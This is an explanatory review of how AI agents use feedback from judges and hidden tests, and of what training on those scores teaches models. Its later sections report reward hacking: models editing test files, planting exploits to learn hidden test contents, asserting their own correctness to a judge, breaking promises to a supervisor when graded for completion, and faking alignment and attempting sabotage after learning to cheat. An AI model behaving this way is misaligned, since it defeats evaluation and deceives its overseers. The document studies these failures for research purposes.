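Revising against a rubric can raise the score quickly. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model reviewed ten scientific papers and a judge graded its reviews on ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47 out of 1. Another model then rewrote the instruction once, using the criteria that the reviews had failed, and the score rose to 0.85. An expert's instruction scored 0.82, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment does not show that the revised instruction was better. The model had also written the revised instruction to meet the same criteria that the judge used for the final score.

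Repeated revision also affects how reliable a judge's approval is. Suppose a judge always recognises a satisfied criterion but wrongly accepts 5% of unsatisfied ones. An agent revises only the criteria it failed, and each revision has a 20% chance of fixing the problem. In each round, 20% of the revised criteria pass because the agent fixed them, and another 4% pass by mistake. If the agent continues until everything passes, one in six of the criteria it revised will have passed by mistake. This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive the judge, because it stops revising a criterion as soon as the judge accepts it.

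The effect can be much larger when a model has adapted to its judge over many rounds of training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), trained models had learned to claim that their answers were correct, and the judge could give these answers high scores. When the researchers told the judge not to reward such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it accepted, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The stricter instructions may also have lowered the scores of honest answers, so removing false credit may not explain the whole fall.

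One trained model produced groups of eight answers to the same prompt, and in 41.2% of these groups all eight answers received full marks under the original rubric. A judge that gives every answer full marks can no longer guide improvement, even if some answers are much better than others.

Even a perfectly accurate judge can give misleading scores if the rubric is incomplete. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that a response can violate an essential criterion without losing points if the rubric omits it. If the rubric doesn't reward accurate citations, for example, an agent would even gain by dropping them to make room for whatever it does reward. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work found that fixed rubrics become outdated as models change, and that gains under a model's own grading may not carry over to a stronger judge.

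Agreement with experts on ordinary first drafts is therefore not enough to justify using a judge to guide agents' revisions. Evaluators should also have experts grade a sample of the final versions, where work that satisfies the judge but not the experts will be most common. They can also withhold some criteria from the feedback and use them only for the final score.

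## Learning within a run compared with repeated attempts

An agent learns within a run if it uses earlier feedback to make its later attempts better than fresh ones would be. Suppose that in the complaint task an agent discovers after ten submissions that it has been missing sarcastic praise, and its next method scores 76%. The agent has learned something if a new agent without that feedback would typically score 70%, but not if the new agent would also score 76%. A rise in the best score so far doesn't show that the agent has learned, because that score can rise through luck alone.

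The language model's weights are set in training and stay fixed during a run, so the agent must store what it learns elsewhere. One place is its context, the text the model can read at once, which includes its instructions, its past actions and the judge's replies. Context is limited, and when it fills up, the supporting software usually replaces older text with a summary. The agent can also save test scripts, old scores and written notes as files. The artifact preserves earlier work too, because a repaired fault stays repaired even if the agent keeps no record of the fix.

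### Context, notes and inherited work

Two experiments in *EdgeBench* provide evidence about which of these stores matters. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. If the main benefit were remembering more of a long run, the gap should have grown.

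The other experiment replaced one continuing session with a series of new ones, each lasting at most two hours. Each new session had no memory of the previous conversation but inherited the workspace and a progress file, to which the software added the judge's feedback. Over 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with this loop and 42.6 without it, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with it and 26.1 without it. Scores on single tasks rose or fell by 20 points or more, so the small average gains are weak evidence that the loop helps. Losing the conversation between sessions did no visible harm, which suggests that files and the artifact can preserve most of the information a long run needs.

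*AgentGA* (2026) also passed work between sessions, in 16 data-science competitions. A single agent told to run 180 experiments stopped early in 14 of the competitions, once after only 29 experiments. In 11 of those 14, it had found its best development score in the last fifth of its experiments, so it was probably still improving. A system that handed earlier work to fresh agents and asked each for only three experiments beat the single agent's development score in 11 of the 14 competitions. Part of that gain must come from running for longer.

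### EdgeBench's restart experiment

*EdgeBench* tests learning within a run by comparing two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In one, the agent ran continuously and kept its workspace, artifacts and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, and between attempts the software discarded everything except the best score. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

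The model, the tasks and the total time were the same in both conditions. The comparison also allows for luck, since the restart figure takes the best of six independent tries. These controls make the comparison much better evidence of learning than a rising curve. Its precision is limited because the continuous figure averages three runs per task, while the restart figure at 12 hours relies on one set of six attempts per task.

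Whether restarting should win depends on how the chance of success changes during an attempt. Let F(t) be the probability that an attempt succeeds within t hours. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gives a formula for restarts that cost nothing, which for six two-hour attempts becomes

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − F(2))^6.

If 20% of attempts succeed within two hours, at least one of six independent two-hour attempts will succeed 74% of the time. One continuous 12-hour attempt is better only if its chance of success, F(12), is above 74%. The two are equal if an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next hour. The continuous attempt is better if that chance rises enough during the run, as it should when an agent is learning.

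Restarting, however, means repeating the setup. Suppose an agent learns nothing from its failures, and each attempt spends half an hour reading documents and setting up tools, then succeeds at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour. A continuous 12-hour run has 11.5 productive hours and succeeds 68% of the time. Splitting the same 12 hours into six attempts leaves nine productive hours and lowers the success rate to 59%. Repeated setup alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in EdgeBench.

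*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found a related effect when GPT-5.6-Sol worked through a series of tasks, either keeping its state from earlier tasks or starting each one afresh. Keeping its state raised the final score by less as the time per task grew from 15 minutes to an hour. With more time, the fresh agent could explore the task for itself and catch up.

On long tasks, a continuous run can also outperform repeated shorter attempts without the agent learning anything from feedback. An agent that needs five hours to write a working program cannot finish it in a two-hour attempt, however many attempts it gets. A continuous agent can keep its half-finished program and complete it. *EdgeBench* counts keeping that partial work as experience.

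The continuous agent also keeps the judge's answers. With a two-minute cooldown, it could collect about 360 of them, while each restarted agent could collect about 60 and would then lose them. If some of the 6.9-point gain came from fitting the hidden tests, this comparison would count it as learning. Scoring the final artifacts from both conditions on new cases would prevent that.

A third group of agents would help separate the other explanations. These agents would restart every two hours with the latest artifact, but without notes or past feedback. If they matched the continuous runs, the benefit would come from keeping the artifact. If they did only as well as the complete restarts, the feedback history would matter more.

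### What the learning curve can show

*EdgeBench* averages the best-so-far scores over all 134 tasks and describes their rise with a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b).

Here t is elapsed time and Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches. The curve reaches half of Smax at time tmid, and b controls how steeply it rises when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. Solving for the three parameters from these three scores gives Smax = 54.3, tmid = 0.83 hours and b = 1.06. The curve then predicts a score at 12 hours of

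54.3 / (1 + (0.83/12)^1.06) = 51.3,

which is exactly the average that ByteDance Seed reports. Another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points.

The published curves also fit very closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of at least 0.997 for all five models. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predict the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. Individual tasks instead show long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the fit improves as more tasks are averaged.

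Other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well. In the table, the published error is how far each curve typically misses ByteDance Seed's 12-, 28- and 72-hour data. The last two columns come from fitting each curve to the same three scores for Opus 4.8. The log-linear curve passes as close to those scores as possible, and the others pass through them exactly.

| Curve | Published error, in points | Predicted score at 12 hours | Ceiling |
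|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| Weibull | 0.404 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Log-linear | 0.717 | 53.4 | None |

The four S-curves agree closely at 12 hours, but their ceilings differ by up to 3.4 points. The fit is therefore useful for short forecasts but unreliable for estimating how good an agent could eventually become.

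ByteDance Seed explains the log-sigmoid with a model in which each solved part of a task helps the agent solve the parts that remain. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached. Progress is slow at first, when there is little to build on, and slow again near the end, when little remains. The model assumes

dx/d(ln t) = b × x(1 − x),

and the solution is the log-sigmoid. Time enters as a logarithm because the model also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required.

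An agent that learns nothing can produce the same curve, though. Suppose every task is simply solved or unsolved, and the agent keeps making independent attempts that succeed at a rate of λ per hour. It then solves a task by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Some tasks are harder than others, so let λ vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/tmid. The average over tasks is

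1 − tmid/(tmid + t) = 1 / (1 + tmid/t).

This is a log-sigmoid with b = 1, very close to the 1.06 calculated for Opus 4.8. The agent solves easy tasks early and hard ones late, which is enough to produce this shape even when no attempt builds on an earlier one.

*EdgeBench* acknowledges that the data cannot identify the log-sigmoid as the correct curve, and says it prefers that curve for its mechanism. It treats the Weibull curve as the natural result of repeated sampling, but that applies to a single task with a fixed chance of success, not to an average over tasks of varying difficulty. The restart experiment is the main evidence for learning, and the shape of the curve adds very little.

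### Useful submissions and learning speed

Another possible sign of learning is the share of submissions that set a new best score. *EdgeBench* reports that, among its five models, GPT-5.4 had the highest share over 12 hours but finished well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The share doesn't reflect the size of each improvement, so an agent that makes many small improvements can finish behind one that makes a few large ones.

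The share also depends on how often an agent submits. If all submissions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the k-th has a 1/k chance of being the best so far. The expected number of new bests in N submissions is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is 4.7 for 60 submissions and 6.0 for 224. The expected share therefore falls from 7.8% to 2.7%, even though the agent is no worse at using feedback. The gravitational-wave run had 27 useful improvements, far more than such luck would produce.

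ByteDance Seed's description of agents' behavior is more informative than the share. Stronger agents first build something they can submit, then make focused changes and undo those that fail. Weaker agents more often trust a misleading local check, change several unrelated things at once or pursue an idea that the judge's feedback has already ruled out.

*EdgeBench* also claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It defines learning speed as the average gain in score over two hours, measured on 18 tasks where different models' first attempts scored similarly, at about 6.9 points on average. The gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which is a doubling about every 74 days. The three-month figure comes instead from a line fitted to the two leading models at each release date.

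Choosing tasks with similar first scores reduces the advantage of a model that already knows the answer, but does not remove it. An agent may submit something crude to check the file format, then apply what it already knew. Two hours of work would probably raise its score even without feedback from the judge. More frequent submissions do not fully explain the trend, since a larger share of later models' submissions were also improvements.

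Newer agents gain much more in two hours on these tasks, and part of that gain may come from better knowledge or faster work. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because an agent that starts at 6.9 points out of 100 can gain at most 93.1.

### When fresh attempts do as well

In MLE-bench's machine-learning competitions, experience made less difference. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four ways of dividing 24 hours into separate sessions. Three passed earlier solutions and notes on to later sessions, while the fourth started every session afresh. No two of the four differed significantly. The largest gap was between the search that balances new and proven ideas and the independent sessions, with the search scoring 2.7 percentile points higher (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6). That interval includes zero, but also an advantage nearly as large as EdgeBench's 6.9 points, although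 the two scales differ.

A single continuous session earned medals significantly more often than all four. But part of its lead in percentile rank over independent attempts came from choosing better among its submissions, since its selection gap was much smaller. That lead would shrink under EdgeBench's measure, which counts the best submission by the judge's own score. Experience may have mattered less here because Brilliantov and colleagues' agents never saw a hidden test score, so they had less to learn from. It may also have mattered less because standard methods, which a fresh agent already knows, work well in these competitions.

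Wang and colleagues, whose parallel teams shared notes, found that starting a second attempt worked better than continuing the first on one of EdgeBench's own tasks, classifying the nodes of a graph. In 101 runs by a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12, while the better of two independent six-hour attempts averaged 57.6.

Runs on this task varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10.5 points at six hours. The best of two equally good attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5.9 points here, so a longer run would have had to improve by about that much after six hours to match the best of two six-hour attempts. Restarting is less useful when a model keeps improving within a run or when its runs all score about the same. The six-hour scores come from runs planned for 12 hours, so an agent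 told at the start that it had only six might have scored even higher.

In other experiments too, the better choice between one long run and several short ones varies between models. In the robotics experiments of *SEAR* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol scored higher with the best of three short attempts than with one long session. *SEAR* warns that the two approaches may not use equal computing, because each restart receives its own submission allowance. According to *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), Hu and colleagues' *Infrathon* experiments with two models also found that the better choice depended on the model.

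Combining learning within a run with fresh starts may work better than relying on either alone. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used recorded runs to estimate the best result from 40 iterations of writing a control program. The expected reward was 36.4 when starting afresh every time and 45.4 with the best combination of run lengths. The 95% intervals do not overlap, although choosing the best combination after the fact favors it somewhat.

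### Agents that build on one another's work

Agents can also learn from feedback that other agents received. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by comparing AIRA2, whose agents build on a shared collection of programs, with eight isolated agents that started each attempt from scratch, with no memory of earlier ones. Both setups used eight GPUs and the same hidden scoring.

| Percentile rank after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
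|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that share results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Isolated agents | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Between 24 and 72 hours, the sharing agents gained 4.2 points and the isolated agents gained 1.2. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the final difference of 10.8 points has a standard error of about 4.9, so it is probably not due to chance, though it could be. The isolated agents leveled off at about the same rank as a one-GPU version of AIRA2 that built on its own earlier programs and reached 63.5. The isolated agents' seven extra GPUs helped them improve faster at the start but barely raised their final rank.

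No single agent in AIRA2 needs a long memory. The system retains experience mostly as a collection of programs and their scores, which determine where the next agent starts. Like EdgeBench's restart experiment, this setup doesn't separate the value of inheriting a good program from the value of having information about why it is good.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a team of ten agents scored higher on average than the best of ten agents working separately on eight of 12 tasks. The team's shared notes mostly reported what an agent had tried and what it scored, so the others could avoid repeating a failed experiment. On one of the other four tasks, almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little to share.

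### Improvement and plateaus in game competitions

Yang and colleagues' game competition shows in more detail what agents do with feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place against the archived human programs in six of the 12 games, and no model did so in the other six. The length of the rules seems to matter, since at least one model came first in five of the six games with the shortest rule descriptions but in only one of the six with the longest.

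In GLM-5.3's run on *Dorado*, a game in which players mine gold and train heroes, the improvements built on one another. The agent's program rose from 35th place to 14th as the agent learned to spread its miners across different mines and track when each mine was open. The program then rose to third as the agent concentrated its upgrades on two heroes while protecting its mining income. The second change relied on income from the first, so this looks more like learning than luck. However, the study did not compare such runs with fresh attempts, so its results don't show how much the accumulated experience helped.

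More feedback of the same kind often failed to help. Yang and colleagues continued four disappointing GLM-5.3 runs until each had three times its original budget of matches and evaluations. The agent's program rose from 26th to 19th in *Miracle* and from 9th to 6th in *AntWar2*, but its best results in *Generals* and *LOTA* did not change.

In three games, GLM-5.3 did better with detailed replays of its small matches than when it learned only whether it had won. Among the choices of opponents, playing only the four strongest programs gave the worst result in all three games, perhaps because an agent learns little from losing the same way every time.

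The team also gave the agent replays of matches between other programs instead of replays of its own matches, while still letting it evaluate its own program 16 times. In *Miracle*, GLM-5.3 reached 15th place this way, higher than with its own matches and three times the budget. Its own matches may have repeated the same mistakes, while the other programs used strategies it had not thought of. But in *AntWar*, the agent finished fifth with its own replays and 19th with those of other programs.

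## What a model learns when these scores are used in training

An agent loses what it learned during a run when evaluators delete its files and context, because the model's weights have not changed. Developers can make such learning permanent by using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, and a training program adjusts its weights to make the behavior in its high-scoring attempts more likely. The hidden tests then influence every later agent built on that model, as well as measuring the current one.

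### From a hidden score to new weights

One common form of reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task.
2. The judge scores the artifact from each attempt and sends the scores to the training program. The model never has to see them.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
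4. The program changes the weights to make the actions in attempts with a positive advantage slightly more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage slightly less likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

Suppose four attempts score 40, 50, 55 and 75. Their average is 55, so their advantages are −15, −5, 0 and +20. The best attempt may contain hundreds of actions, many of them pointless, but the program reinforces them all because the score doesn't measure what each one contributed. Over many attempts, the effects on pointless actions tend to cancel out, since these actions are about as common in bad attempts as in good ones.

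For the agent, such a score is an unseen measurement. For the weights, it is feedback.

### How much information reaches the weights

Suppose developers train a model on the complaint task and let each agent submit only its final list. The model makes eight attempts before each of 1,000 updates, so the training program receives 8,000 exact scores, although no agent is shown one. These scores can carry up to about 80,000 bits, while the hidden labels contain only 1,000 bits. A stricter submission budget within each run would not reduce this total. If the judge returned only a yes or no, the scores could still carry up to 8,000 bits.

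The ordinary update can extract the labels even if nobody intends it to. Each correct label raises its list's score by 0.1 points, so if the model starts by labeling at random, correct labels are slightly more common in lists with a positive advantage. For each message, we can add up the advantages of the lists that call it a complaint and subtract those of the lists that don't. The sign of the result gives the correct label with a probability of about Φ(√(k/n)), where k is the number of lists, n is the number of messages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 60% after 60 lists, 78% after 600 and 99.8% after 8,000. The method is very close to Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack, with advantages in place of votes.

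This calculation assumes that the model can adjust its answer to each message separately, which amounts to memorising the messages. A real model might first learn a general rule for complaints, because one good rule improves hundreds of labels at once.

The risk to any one set of hidden tests is much smaller if the model attempts each task only a few times. If it makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks and each attempt gets a yes-or-no reward, the training program receives at most 8 bits about the tests for any one task. But it can receive up to 8,000 bits about what the tasks have in common, including the tendencies of a judge that scores all of them.

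A model probably retains far less than these limits allow. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed this on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to Zhang's Chinese-language account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that imitation training makes a model match every token of an example, while reinforcement learning gives it a single bit, right or wrong. Another guest, Charlie O'Neill, said that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little and so can add little new knowledge. If so, a model should more readily learn one habit that raises its score on every task than a thousand separate answers.

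Developers who use hidden tests as rewards need different tasks to evaluate the trained model. Because the model was trained on the old tasks, rerunning them is not an independent test, even if the new agent has no notes or earlier scores.

### KLong and rewards from a rubric

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric judge to train a model on tasks that can take about 12 hours. The agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write code that reproduces its results, without access to the official code. To get enough tasks, the team built software that collects papers from major conferences and writes a rubric for each from the paper and its official code.

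The judge's scores affected the model's weights even before reinforcement learning began. The team first trained the model to imitate thousands of runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and used the scores to help decide which runs to keep.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using time limits of two, four and then six hours. When the time ran out, the judge scored the code the agent had written. Long attempts didn't fit in the model's context, so the team cut each one into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the task and the agent's reading of the paper, and received a reward from the judge.

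The team measured the result on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers whose authors wrote the rubrics.

| Training so far | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General training | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long runs added | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added 6.7 points. Those points are more convincing because the judge that awarded them was not the one used in training. The training reward came from gpt-oss-120b using software-written rubrics, while PaperBench's official judge is o3-mini using human-written ones. Liu and colleagues chose a different judge partly to save money and partly to avoid optimizing directly for the official one. Two language models can make the same mistakes, though, so some of the gain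 may still come from learning what such judges score highly.

The team also compared the two judges on three other models. Both ranked the models in the same order, but the training judge gave higher scores, by 1.4 points for the weakest model and 8.4 for the strongest. The matching order is weak evidence that the judges rank models alike, because there were only three models and their scores were far apart.

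Evidence that the training helped on other kinds of task is weaker. After reinforcement learning, the model repaired 314 of 500 software faults on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304. It also solved eight of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from seven, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. All three results improved, but each difference could easily be due to chance.

KLong shows that a rubric score can work as a reward for very long tasks. The paper leaves open whether hiding the rubric helped, because the team did not train a second model that could read the rubric.

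### Visible tests, hidden tests and rubrics as rewards

The kind of reward affects which shortcuts training reinforces. When the agent can change the tests, doing so may be easier than solving the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, regardless of how the agent produced it, and both models learned to edit the test files. Agents in *ImpossibleBench* also sometimes edited tests within a run, but in the Redwood models training made the behaviour lasting.

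Hidden tests in a separate container would have made those edits useless, but an agent could still raise its score by finding another way to learn what the tests contain. Højmark and colleagues report that during METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. We can't conclude that training on hidden tests taught the model to do this, but if the exploits worked during training, they would be reinforced.

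A rubric can reward qualities that are hard to test, such as a sensible experimental setup. It also creates an incentive to persuade the judge, as the models in *OPD Before RL* did by declaring their own answers correct.

These cases can't be used to rank the three rewards, because the models, tasks and training methods all differed. A fair comparison would train three copies of one model on the same tasks, giving each copy a different reward, and have experts grade their work on new tasks.

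### How Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking

Beyond these shortcuts, a model may learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

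The researchers separate the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and guides. According to these, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. They train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

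gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The users' opposing preference is essential. In early experiments without it, models inferred that the other parties must want the same thing, so a change in behaviour did not reveal whom the model was trying to please.

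The team applied this method to four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. These are not the released o3. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style, both directions of preference and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three other parties. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints were not just more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uneven on some other sets.

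A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its work only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in points |
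|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at nearly the same rate before it saw any documents. The large change was therefore the drop to 9% with documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty, even though they also described leadership as wanting the task finished. This is encouraging for anyone with an accurate grader, but it suggests that the model may be less honest when nothing is being graded. A second test, in which the agent had a motive to falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern.

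To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The method also distinguished Redwood Research's test-editing models from the originals. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

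The o3 result comes from one training run and may not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method cannot easily tell these explanations apart on a new model, because they had to revise their documents and training extensively before it worked.

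This evidence is about training in general, because the researchers did not vary whether the tests were hidden or how often a judge answered. But the late checkpoint acted on beliefs about a grader without receiving any score from it, so withholding scores during a run would not stop this behaviour.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

More varied training might discourage tricks that work on one task and usually fail on the next, but it may also favor strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts this second effect when the amount of computing is fixed. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework the paper introduces for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

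A simplified calculation makes the prediction plausible. Suppose training spreads its attempts evenly over N environments. Each environment has its own trick that earns full reward, and the model initially tries that trick with probability q. Working out what the grader wants earns full reward everywhere, and the model initially tries this with probability p. Other behaviour earns nothing. Training can reinforce a strategy only when the model tries it, so the number of relevant attempts a rare strategy needs before it becomes common is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its initial probability. Every attempt is relevant to the general strategy, but only one in N is relevant to a particular trick. The general strategy therefore needs about 1/p attempts and the tricks about N/q, in the same units, so the general strategy spreads first if

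N > q/p.

If the model initially tries each trick 1% of the time and the general strategy 0.01% of the time, the general strategy spreads first once there are more than 100 environments. If the general strategy were half as common at the start, the threshold would double to 200 environments. *Physics of RL*, using a separate toy model, reports the same kind of boundary, which is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

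Doing the task properly is also a general strategy, so varied training environments favor it as well as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest work only where the grader rewards something other than good work, or where honest work is harder. This point matters most for feedback design, because adding a hundred environments whose judges share one weakness would give the model a hundred chances to learn it.

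Apollo Research reports that experiments with several training methods and models support its framework. Those results are evidence for the general account of how traits spread, but the claim about variety is derived from that account. Testing the claim directly would require changing only the number of environments while holding computing fixed. The o3 checkpoints can't provide such a test because the later ones had received more training.

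### What Anthropic's models learned from cheating

Rewarding one kind of cheating can change a model's behaviour well outside the tasks where it cheated. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model ways to cheat on coding tests, through synthetic documents or instructions, and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to feign agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent.

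Safety training on ordinary chat requests made the model behave well in chats, but the bad behaviour persisted in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, is meant to let a model earn the reward by cheating without learning to act against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues call it only a partial remedy, citing later work in which models trained this way still generalized badly.

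The study is mostly about training in general, and the researchers made cheating more likely by teaching the model how to do it. It also does not compare hidden tests with visible ones. But it suggests that a weak judge can do considerably more harm in training than in evaluation. A test that accepts a false solution produces one wrong score in an evaluation, but in training it can teach a model to cheat and perhaps to do worse things elsewhere. Inoculation may limit the damage, but the model still learns to cheat, so developers also need a judge that rejects false solutions.
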